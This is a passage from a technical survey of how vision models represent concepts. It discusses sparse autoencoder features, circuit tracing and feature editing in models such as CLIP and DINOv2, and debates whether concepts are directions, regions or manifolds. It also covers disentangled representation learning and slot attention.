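Looking at examples doesn't scale to thousands of features, so Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score. The score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, as measured by a separate encoder, DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures strongly activate the feature. A feature that responds only to koalas scores close to 1. In the CLIP layers they examined, the best original neuron scored 0.01 and the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the neurons.

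In a test of the score against human judgement, people saw two sets of 16 top-activating pictures and chose the set that looked more focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores were almost equal and 93.5% when they were far apart.

The score seems to capture whether pictures look alike, but the formula creates part of the gap between neurons and SAE features. It rescales each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1. Because an ordinary neuron takes both positive and negative values, most pictures end up near the middle and count heavily, whereas an SAE feature is exactly zero for most pictures, and those don't count at all. A neuron whose top pictures all showed parrots could therefore still score near zero. Separate tests are needed to show whether people can predict SAE features on new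 pictures and whether the features beat random baselines.

The concepts an SAE finds can also change when it is retrained. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) trained the same top-k SAE on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed. After matching directions across runs as closely as possible, it found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54. As a rough reading, the paper suggests that half the concepts are replaced in a rerun. This weakens the finding about Brazil, since a concept missing from one DINOv2 dictionary might appear in another.

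The proposed remedy, an archetypal SAE, keeps its directions close to real data by building each one as a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres from the embeddings. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. It reached a similarity of 0.93 between runs while explaining almost as much variance as the top-k SAE (89.3% against 89.5%). Its features for DINOv2 included the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers.

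Some of that stability follows from the constraint itself, and a stable dictionary can still be wrong. Fel and colleagues therefore made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each object had its own feature. The best single feature for an object detected it with about 95% accuracy in the archetypal dictionaries, compared with 81% in the top-k one. This is better evidence than the stability figure because the objects in each collage are known, although collages are much simpler than ordinary scenes.

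In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for features that several encoders share. They fitted one dictionary of 6,144 features to three encoders: SigLIP (which learned from captions, as CLIP did), a transformer that learned from labels, and DINOv2. At each training step, the autoencoder computes features from one encoder's embeddings and uses them to reconstruct the embeddings of all three. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in each encoder, and the shared features included colours, bolts and dog faces. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including features for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

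Joint training favours shared features, so it may overstate how alike the encoders are. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with SAEs trained on each encoder alone, and only 23% to 38% of the joint dictionary's features had a reasonably close match (cosine similarity above 0.5). The most widely shared features matched more often.

Researchers can also use SAEs to track how features develop. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small transformer on labelled photographs for 300 passes through the data and fitted SAEs to its class token at many checkpoints and in every layer. They matched features by comparing how each one ranked the same test pictures. After the first pass, 70 of 825 active features were specific to one class of object, and by the end 461 of 1,406 were. Many features also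 moved to earlier layers, mostly in the first part of training, while at most about 4% moved deeper. The deeper layers stabilised first. These results come from a network trained on labels, which may be why class-specific features became so common.

### What makes a feature activate

A map of active patches can mislead, because the cause of an activation may be elsewhere in the picture. Attention layers pass information between patches, so the embedding of a piece of floor may contain information about an object across the room. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they named "Despair" that activated most strongly on a patch of floor in the background.

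They trace a feature's activation backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until every patch of the original picture has a score. For "Despair", the highest scores fell on spilled pills, and the feature became active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. A feature that seemed to represent an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better.

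Han and colleagues tested the method by adding patches to a blank picture in order of their scores. This restored the activation faster than adding the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and the patches that caused the activation were rare before layer 9 and rose to about 14% at layer 22. Maps of active patches are thus a fair guide for most features, but are least reliable in the late layers, which supply most of the embeddings people use.

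### Following a decision through the layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* goes further and replaces the residual stream at each layer with SAE features plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. The importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

where m is the score for the class of interest and u′ is the typical (median) value of u. The product estimates how much the class score would change, by way of d, if u returned to its typical value. Starting from the last layer and keeping only the most important connections gives a small circuit.

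For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for green. Features for round shapes join at layer 6 and narrow to round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9. To measure how much such circuits explain, the study reset all other features to their typical values and checked how much of the class score remained. On average across circuit sizes, feature circuits kept 94% of the score in the label-trained transformer, compared with 61% for circuits of neurons and 30% for randomly chosen features.

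The random circuits make this a fair comparison, and it favours directions over single coordinates. But the comparison concerns the residual stream, so it has little bearing on Cammarata's claim about neurons inside the layers. The circuits also average over patches and skip the attention step, so they show which features lead to which others but not how the network moves information between patches.

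One circuit suggested that the network recognised freight cars partly through a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars but doesn't make something one. If so, removing that feature should make the network less likely to confuse graffiti with freight cars. The study found such features for seven classes, each time from the circuit of a single picture, and switched them off. A score for telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and overall accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). A method that analysed each class's entire training set reached 0.917.

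### Editing features to change the output

Stevens and colleagues give a general recipe for such edits:

1. Encode the embedding e as features z and compute the reconstruction ê.
2. Save the reconstruction error, e − ê.
3. Change the chosen feature and decode again.
4. Add the saved error back.
5. Pass the edited embedding to the rest of the system and compare the output with the original.

Adding the error back preserves everything the SAE failed to capture, but it can also restore part of the concept the edit was meant to remove. In the toy example, the reconstruction of the patch with a wheel and fur was off by (0.24, 0.48). Setting the wheel feature to zero and adding that error gives (0, 0.8), whereas a patch with fur alone would be (−0.6, 0.8). The edited embedding still contains 60% of the wheel. An edit that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

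Stevens and colleagues used this method to change features for birds' markings, and a classifier's choice of species changed as they expected. They also suppressed the features for "sand" or "grass" in a system that labels every region of a picture, and the labels for the rest of the scene stayed the same.

Pach and colleagues edited the image encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA without changing its language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem became about pencils. When they set a "knife" feature to a negative value, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries beside them.

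They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, asking LLaVA to describe the white picture in one word. On average, the similarity between that word and the pictures that activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, a picture and its correct class name score 0.283, and a picture and a random class name score 0.185. The average increase was therefore about half the gap between the scores for random and correct names.

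The largest test on image generators is *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 150 SAEs on two models that generate pictures from text. To find a feature for "red dress", it takes the 64 patches that activate each feature most strongly, embeds them with SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and text in the same space, and picks the feature whose patches best match the text. The most successful version first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" to focus the search on the colour. While the generator redraws the picture, *D-Scope* adds the feature's direction only to the patches inside the dress.

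The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering changes of colour, material, texture and shape. Xu and colleagues compared the single directions with a reference edit that draws on much more information, namely the difference between the generator's internal activations for the original picture and for the desired one. The best dictionaries achieved 78% to 86% of the reference edit's improvement, depending on the generator. That is a lot for a single feature, but the figure is generous because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to pick the feature and to grade the result.

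The same study found that a dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still be nearly useless. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, which left very few to choose from for an edit. Edits could also change other parts of the picture. Doubling the strength of one feature for "red dress" brought the dress no closer to the request and nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

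## The view that concepts are regions and curves, not directions

If "red" is a direction, moving an embedding further along it should make a dress redder. One of the *D-Scope* edits failed to do this, possibly because it used a poor feature. But some researchers suspect that a concept may instead fill a limited region of the embedding space or follow a curve through it, in which case moving further in one direction would eventually stop strengthening the concept.

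The fullest case for this view concerns DINOv2, and it began from the opposite assumption, that concepts are directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE on DINOv2's embeddings, with 32,000 features, eight of them active per token. It explained more than 88% of the variance. Each picture gave 261 tokens: 256 patches, one class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture.

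### Which features each task uses

If an embedding is roughly a sum of feature directions dₖ, each scaled by the feature's strength zₖ, the score from a linear probe with weights w splits into one term per feature, zₖ(w·dₖ). The average of that term over many pictures measures how much the probe relies on the feature.

Probes for naming objects used features from across the dictionary. For several classes, one of the three most important was what Fel, Wang and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature. The one for rabbits is active on the patches around a rabbit and inactive on the rabbit itself. The activation disappears if the rabbit is masked, so the feature isn't a background detector. The researchers interpret it as a kind of negation (there is a rabbit, but not here), although the 2026 conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* says it may just be evidence about the rabbit spread over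 other patches. Either way, a map of active patches would wrongly suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

All of the top 50 features for segmentation, the task of labelling every region of a picture, followed the edges of objects, such as limbs, towers or the spines of a sea urchin. To study depth, the team removed one kind of cue at a time from pictures and watched which features weakened. Although DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, it had three groups of depth features, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to abrupt changes in the fineness of texture. Some features responded to a mix of these cues.

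### Tokens that describe the whole picture

Hundreds of features were active only on the registers, and one was active only on the class token. The register features responded to motion blur, lighting, artistic style and wide-angle distortion, which are properties of the whole scene.

In the original DINOv2, about 2% of patch tokens have embeddings of unusually high norm (length), mostly in background areas with little detail. The usual explanation, recounted in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), is that the network reuses these patches to store information about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues added registers in 2023 to store that information separately, and the patch maps became smoother.

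Varma and colleagues then trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens, at layer 8 of a small DINOv2, and had a vision-language model describe the patches that activated each feature. Register features seemed to represent high-level concepts, and high-norm patch features texture and background. The second finding is hard to interpret because high-norm patches sit in plain background, so the image there will look like texture whatever the token stores. A cross-check in CLIP's embedding space agreed with the descriptions, though.

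Switching off the five most active register features cut the similarity between the original and altered embeddings by 48%, and switching off the five least active cut it by 47%. Switching off features of high-norm patches cut it by 0.3%. Replacing one register with its average value had little effect, but replacing a second caused an abrupt collapse. The network clearly depends on its registers, but these experiments are weak evidence about what any one register feature means.

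### Where the statistics depart from the hypothesis

The strict form of the linear representation hypothesis requires directions to be nearly orthogonal and rarely active. Fel, Wang and colleagues compared their dictionary with random directions and with a set optimised to be as spread out as possible. Most pairs of features were nearly orthogonal, but strongly aligned pairs were more common than in either of the other sets, and the features that mattered for the same task overlapped most. Features that were often active together were only slightly more likely to point the same way (r = 0.28).

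Three features were active across the whole dataset, and they indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. Up to about layer 8, a linear decoder can recover a patch's exact grid position. By the last layers, position has shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet, much like map coordinates. The patches of a single picture also form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud that stays smooth after position is removed.

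Some of these departures may come from the archetypal SAE. It builds its directions from averages of real embeddings, so if the embeddings cluster, the directions will too. Its feature strengths can't be negative, so a property with two opposite ends needs two features. The dictionary contains nearly opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts, which fit a single straight axis. The findings about position and smoothness don't depend on the dictionary, so they are stronger evidence against the strict hypothesis.

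### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

The proposed alternative starts from convex mixtures of points, which are weighted averages whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Mixtures of two points fill the line segment between them, and mixtures of three fill a triangle. In general, mixtures fill a flat-sided shape called a polytope, whose corners are the archetypes.

The Minkowski sum of two shapes contains every point you can get by adding a point of one to a point of the other. Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, an encoder has many small groups of archetypes, perhaps one for kinds of animal and another for depth. Each embedding uses a few groups, takes one mixture from each, and adds the mixtures:

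x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each group i in use

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i. The weights add up to a fixed total, unlike feature strengths in an SAE, which have no upper limit.

Suppose the animal group has the archetypes cat (0, 0), rabbit (4, 0) and fox (0, 4), and the depth group has near (0, 0) and far (2, 2). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat, halfway back, has the embedding (3, 0) + (1, 1) = (4, 1). All possible embeddings fill a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 2), (2, 6) and (0, 4). A pure rabbit can be anywhere on the edge from (4, 0) to (6, 2), depending on its depth, and patches that are at least three-quarters rabbit fill a band along that edge, so "rabbit" is a region. Steering from (0, 0) to (4, 0) turns a near cat into a near rabbit, but continuing to (8, 0) gives an embedding outside the pentagon, which no picture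 produces.

Attention gives a reason to expect such shapes. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a convex mixture of vectors, which is an average whose weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds the heads' outputs after a linear step. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that the result lies in a Minkowski sum of polytopes. This does not establish the full hypothesis, which needs a fixed set of archetypes, because the averaged vectors come from the picture itself and the polytopes therefore change from picture to picture. The layer also adds its result to the residual stream, which contains much else.

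The experimental support is thin so far. About ten archetypes per picture were enough to rebuild its patch embeddings as accurately as the SAE did. That is strikingly few for a space of 768 dimensions, but the SAE has to use one dictionary for every picture. The archetypes also fell into groups that were active together. In another test, the straight line between two patch embeddings soon left the area where real embeddings lie, while a path through neighbouring embeddings stayed close to it, as it must by construction. The straight-line result fits the hypothesis only if the two patches use different groups of archetypes, because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fel, Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and decline to say that it contradicts the linear hypothesis.

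### Why one layer is not enough

Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers may not be able to work out the parts. In the example, (4, 1) could also be seven-eighths rabbit and one-eighth fox, a quarter of the way back. The ambiguity arises because two groups share a plane, and it can disappear in a space with more dimensions.

A deeper ambiguity is how the archetypes are grouped into properties. In a Minkowski sum, the furthest the whole shape extends in any direction is the sum of how far its parts extend in that direction. Recovering the parts means splitting these known totals into unknown shares, which generally has many solutions. For example, the hexagon with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1) is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. From the hexagon alone, nobody could tell whether the encoder combines two properties with three archetypes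 each or three properties with two each.

Therefore, no extraction method, including SAEs, is guaranteed to find the right parts from the shape of one layer's embeddings alone. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers, where the mixtures are still separate. The proof uses only the outline of the full sum, so how often different embeddings occur, or the fact that few groups are in use at once, might narrow down the possible parts.

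Whether the parts of a representation can be recovered depends on whether concepts are sparse directions or regions and curves, and the mathematical results are more favourable for sparse directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if an exact sparse dictionary exists and inputs combine its features in enough ways, any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

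### Curves cut into pieces

A related argument concerns properties that vary continuously, such as pose, position or hue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats an embedding as a sum of points, each from a smooth curve or surface called a manifold. The simplest manifold is a straight ray.

Suppose an encoder stores hue as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE could use four features that point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and rebuild every hue exactly with at most two active. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The SAE could instead use twelve features spaced 30° apart, each active for a narrow range of hues. A single feature then points within 15° of any hue, so it leaves at most 7% of the squared length unexplained. This is called tiling, and training that rewards having few active features can favour it. Someone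 labelling these twelve features would find "orange" and "yellow" but no sign that they belong to a circle.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs fell in between, spreading each curve over many partly redundant features. Tiling could also help explain why retrained dictionaries differ, because the twelve slices can start anywhere on the circle.

For images, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single directions with blocks of a few directions. The method keeps the blocks with the largest norms and lets the coordinates inside each one vary freely. A block's norm shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show which version of the concept it is. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a DINOv3 block in which one end responds to the bottom of an arch and the other to the top,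 in both viaducts and churches.

In InceptionV1, the method found a single block that was active for curves at every angle, whereas each neuron or SAE feature covers only a slice of the angles. As a curve turns through 360°, 59% of the block's variance comes from components that complete one cycle, 18% from those that complete two, and 12% from those that complete three. The two-cycle components explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. The angle is easier to understand from the group, though the individual neurons are still readable.

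The best test used simulated lighting, so the true values were known. The team rendered twelve 3D models, including a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun. One block tracked the brightness of the light at every height of the sun, and another tracked the amount of shadow. The team chose these blocks because they tracked the lighting of these same models, so it would help to repeat the test with new objects.

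Encoding DINOv3's embeddings also took fewer bits with blocks than with an SAE, and the fewest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to list what is active. Picking 8 blocks out of 32,768 takes about 105 bits, but if each block has three directions, picking the same 24 directions individually takes about 319. In synthetic data, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each part's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE, but those data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure the method assumes.

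Evidence that a network *uses* a curve comes from a much smaller model. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next frame of a game in which a car drives up and down a valley. The image embeddings for different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved an embedding along the curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the frame became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else.

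### The reply from defenders of directions

People who think concepts are directions can accept much of this. A circle lies in a plane, which two directions are enough to describe. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) states a multidimensional linear hypothesis in which each feature has a small subspace of its own. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) sets out a "weak" version in which embeddings form a Minkowski sum of nearly orthogonal manifolds, some of which are straight rays. The block method relies on much the same assumption. Both camps therefore think that embeddings are sums of parts, but they still disagree about the shape of a part.

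A circle may not be a basic unit either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like the one formed by the months can appear when a network compresses one-dimensional features. However, it also describes some features that seem to store coordinates in a way that conflicts with strict linearity.

Sparse dictionaries also remain useful as approximations. Bhalla and colleagues agree that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry, even if in scattered form. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The retraining results for DINOv2 were less encouraging.

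The reply is reasonable, but a linear hypothesis that allows any shape in any small subspace rules out very little. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers have not consistently treated the hypothesis as something an experiment could refute.

### Experiments that could separate the views

The car experiment would be more informative on a large encoder. Researchers could render an object at many angles, leave out those between 40° and 50°, and test how well each method predicts the missing embeddings. A fitted curve can fill the gap, while a dictionary of separate slices may have no feature for it. Researchers could then steer along the curve and along a straight line, using a generator to show the results, to test whether the difference affects the network.

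Steering could also test the Minkowski hypothesis, since the effect should peak at an archetype. Almost any network malfunctions if an edit is large enough, so finding a limit to steering wouldn't be enough to support the hypothesis. The researchers would have to predict beforehand where the peak should be.

One could also train SAEs of increasing size on pictures with known hues. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, larger dictionaries should keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. If hue is a tiled circle, the features for hue should instead keep getting narrower as the dictionary grows. If groups of archetypes come from attention heads, switching off one head should disturb one group much more than the others.

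## The view that readable parts have to be trained in

If the embeddings in one layer fit several different sets of parts, further analysis after training won't show which set is right. Some researchers therefore try to decide before training where the parts will go, through the training objective, the network design or supervision. Many of them aim for a disentangled representation, in which each factor of the data has its own coordinate or block of coordinates. For pictures of chairs, one coordinate would change when the chair turns and another when its legs change style. Many also expected such a representation to be recombinable, because a network that stores shape and colour separately should handle new combinations of the two.

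### How β-VAE works

The best-known method for doing this without labels is the one that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced in *β-VAE* (2017). It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture x into a few coordinates z and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they describe. Training maximises

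E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives the original picture, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's set of bell curves for this picture, and p(z) is a fixed reference in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). For one coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A coordinate that carries no information about the picture has μ = 0 and σ = 1, which gives a divergence of 0, while one that records a value precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, gives about 3.8. The multiplier β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and higher values force the network to keep only the information that helps reconstruction most.

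*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the penalty's average over the dataset into two parts, I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The first part is the amount of information the code contains about the picture, and penalising it makes reconstructions blurry when β is high. The second part pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence, which should separate the factors.

Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on photographs of faces with β = 250 and found separate coordinates for head angle, emotion and hairstyle. An ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. On chairs, β-VAE learned coordinates for width and leg style without labels for either. However, the right β differed between datasets, and Higgins and colleagues chose it either by looking at the results or with a score that needs some labelled examples.

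### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A representation's coordinates can be independent without being meaningful. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot ensure that independent coordinates are meaningful.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two factors, say size and brightness, that vary independently along standard bell curves. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Now define two new quantities:

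u = (size + brightness)/√2 and v = (size − brightness)/√2

This rotates the cloud by 45°. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. So we can't tell from any number of pictures whether the "true" factors are size and brightness or u and v. A network that learned u and v would fit the data perfectly, but both its coordinates would change whenever size alone changed.

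The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, and gives infinitely many such mixtures. The factors don't have to follow bell curves, because one can stretch each factor until it follows one, rotate them together, and then reverse the stretching. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement may still succeed in practice, but only if the method's built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

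Their accompanying experiment changed the field, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets of mostly simple images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. When settings were chosen using one dataset and score, then tested on a different dataset with a different score, they did at least as well as random settings only 54.9% of the time. Locatello and colleagues also did not find that more disentangled models reliably needed fewer labelled examples for later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can be disentangled according to one score but not another.

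### Ways round the theorem

The theorem concerns isolated pictures without labels, so a little extra information can be enough to choose between the two descriptions. In the example, size labels on a few pictures would be enough, since neither u nor v matches them. Pairs of pictures can also work. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song) uses "match pairing", in which the two pictures differ only in certain known factors. If two pictures differ by 2 units of size and nothing else, only the size coordinate changes in the first description, while u and v both change by about 1.4. An objective that rewards changing few coordinates will therefore favour size and brightness over u and v.

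Natural video already contains similar pairs, because a ball that rolls between two frames usually keeps its colour and shape. Locatello and colleagues considered video one of the more promising routes, citing earlier proofs that structure over time can identify mixed signals. It should work best when few things change at once, unlike when a camera pans across a busy street. The sparsity that sparse autoencoders assume can also help select among representations that otherwise fit the data equally well, since rotating a sparse code generally makes it less sparse.

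Another route restricts how pictures can arise from their factors. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, build on a theorem of this kind, which needs neither labels nor video. Its main assumptions are:

- A smooth, reversible function f produces each picture from blocks of numbers z₁, …, z_K, one block per concept.
- f(z) is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block, plus polynomial terms of limited degree that can mix blocks.
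- Every value of every block appears somewhere in training, though many combinations don't.
- The learned model has the same form as f and already separates the blocks correctly on the combinations in training.

Under these conditions the model is also correct on every unseen combination. When there are no mixing terms, this follows from arithmetic, because the picture of a penguin in the desert must equal penguin in snow plus camel in desert minus camel in snow. Real pixels don't add up like this where the penguin hides the background. The polynomial terms allow some interaction, but low-degree polynomials seem poorly suited to modelling the sharp edge where one object covers another. The last assumption is also a strong one, because it requires the separation that Locatello and colleagues showed unlabelled data can't guarantee.

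### Disentangled does not mean recombinable

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models can recombine parts once one of these methods has made them readable. The researchers removed combinations from the training data, then had models reconstruct them. One dataset contained white squares, ellipses and hearts that varied in size, angle and position. In the easy test, training left out a single narrow combination, such as ellipses of a certain size and range of angles in the bottom right corner. In the hard test, it left out every square on the right-hand side, whatever its size or angle, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

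Every model passed the easy test and failed the hard one, regardless of how disentangled it was. A decoder given the true factors, the most disentangled input possible, also failed. When they failed, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues concluded that models passed the easy test by interpolating between similar training pictures.

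That weakens some earlier evidence. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that a model could reconstruct thick 7s and narrow 0s after training without them, but did not check whether an entangled model would do as well. Other results are mixed. The models in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gave some unseen combinations codes that fit sensibly among those for familiar ones. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers using disentangled codes were often no better than chance on new combinations of shape and size, though they did well on a randomly chosen test set.

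In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained a network on pairs of pictures with an instruction such as "take the shape from the second picture". This gave some of the cleanest disentanglement in this literature, with scores typically above 0.95 out of 1. The network handled new pairings of floor colour and wall colour, which affect different pixels, but failed on new pairings of shape and position or shape and object colour, which jointly determine the same pixels. The errors began in the encoder, which gave unseen combinations the codes of familiar ones. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made the same mistake.

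This is strong evidence against inferring that representations are recombinable because they are disentangled. A disentanglement score describes how the encoder represents images like those in training, which doesn't determine how it will represent new kinds of images. However, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and recombination as unclear and treats interacting factors as the hard case.

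Montero, Ludwig and colleagues suggested that networks may also need a way to bind factors together without losing their independence. Sun and colleagues use a mathematical scheme for this called the tensor product representation. Each type of property has a "role" vector, each value has a "filler", and the embedding is the sum of the products of each role and its filler. For the imaginary encoder Q, let shape be +1 for a disc and −1 for a square, and colour +1 for red and −1 for blue. Then shape × (1, 1) + colour × (1, −1) gives all four of Q's embeddings, even though neither factor has a coordinate to itself. Sun and colleagues train networks to produce embeddings close to such sums, and report better disentanglement scores than conventional methods and better results when labelled data are scarce.

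### Slot attention

Other researchers bind properties by object instead. Object-centric learning gives each object its own vector, called a slot, so that "red" and "disc" belong together because they are in the same slot. The standard method comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts from the patch embeddings of an ordinary encoder and works as follows:

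1. Draw K slots at random from one learned distribution.
2. Score the match between every patch and every slot with a dot product, after learned linear transformations of both.
3. For each patch, apply a softmax across the slots, so that its shares add up to 1. With scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second 12%.
4. Replace each slot's input with the average of the patches, weighted by its shares.
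5. Update the slot from its old value and this new input, using a small recurrent network, and return to step 2. Three rounds are typical.

Researchers describe the slots as competing, because when one slot takes a larger share of a patch, less is left for the others. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 over the patches instead, so every slot could concentrate on the same patch. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to k-means clustering, with the slots as movable cluster centres.

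A decoder draws each slot separately, along with a mask that marks where the drawing should show, then merges the drawings. The whole system learns by reducing the error in the merged picture, so training needs no object labels. Because all slots come from the same distribution, a user can add more after training for a scene with more objects.

On pictures of simple 3D shapes, the grouping of pixels matched the true objects with a score of 98.8, where 100 is perfect and 0 is about chance. A version that replaced the competition with a plain network scored 60.4. Both scores ignore the background.

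Slot attention also did better on recombination. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, removed half the colours of a pill-shaped object from training. Slot attention reconstructed the missing colours with an error of 9.8, against 180 for an ordinary autoencoder. Errors below 20 are usually hard to see. Slot attention did poorly on hearts at new angles, perhaps because no training picture shows the heart's notch at those angles.

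To test that explanation, they used shapes made of five squares, which all share the same straight edges and right angles. A simplified model with one slot then reconstructed familiar shapes at new angles, as well as three new shapes. Most of the experiments used a single random seed.

The same model is a reason not to treat readable and recombinable as one property. A linear classifier couldn't identify the shape from the model's embeddings. A nonlinear classifier could, but it failed on the held-out combinations that the model itself had reconstructed.

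### Real scenes and segmentation models

Rebuilding pixels works poorly as a training signal for complicated photographs, so later systems start from a large pretrained encoder and rebuild its feature maps, as *FORLA* (2025) explains. DINOSAUR, for example, rebuilds features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. This is already a compromise, since the slots group features that large-scale pretraining produced. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) found that such models transfer fairly well to new datasets after training on real photographs, but don't improve with more training data at current model sizes.

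Meanwhile, segmentation models learned to outline almost any object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with slot methods on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 scanned real objects each. The best slot method, a fine-tuned DINOSAUR, scored 29.9 for how well its masks overlapped the objects. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes, but HQES, trained on about 151,000 pictures, scored 63.8, and Meta's Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million, scored 69.7.

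Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely a solved problem. But their comparison doesn't refute the idea that parts have to be trained in, because segmentation models learn from pictures with the outlines of objects marked. Their success therefore favours supervision over unsupervised design. Outlining an object also doesn't separate its properties. Another encoder has to turn the cut-out object into an embedding, which may still mix its colour and shape.

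Cutting objects out does have practical benefits. On pictures with misleading backgrounds, a classifier given masked objects reached 78.5% accuracy with HQES masks and 71.5% with DINOSAUR masks. Picking the right object out of many masks remains difficult, and one of the study's selection rules uses the correct label, which a real system wouldn't have. Rubinstein and colleagues also found little evidence for the older claim that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples. *When Slots Compete* proposes merging some slots during training.

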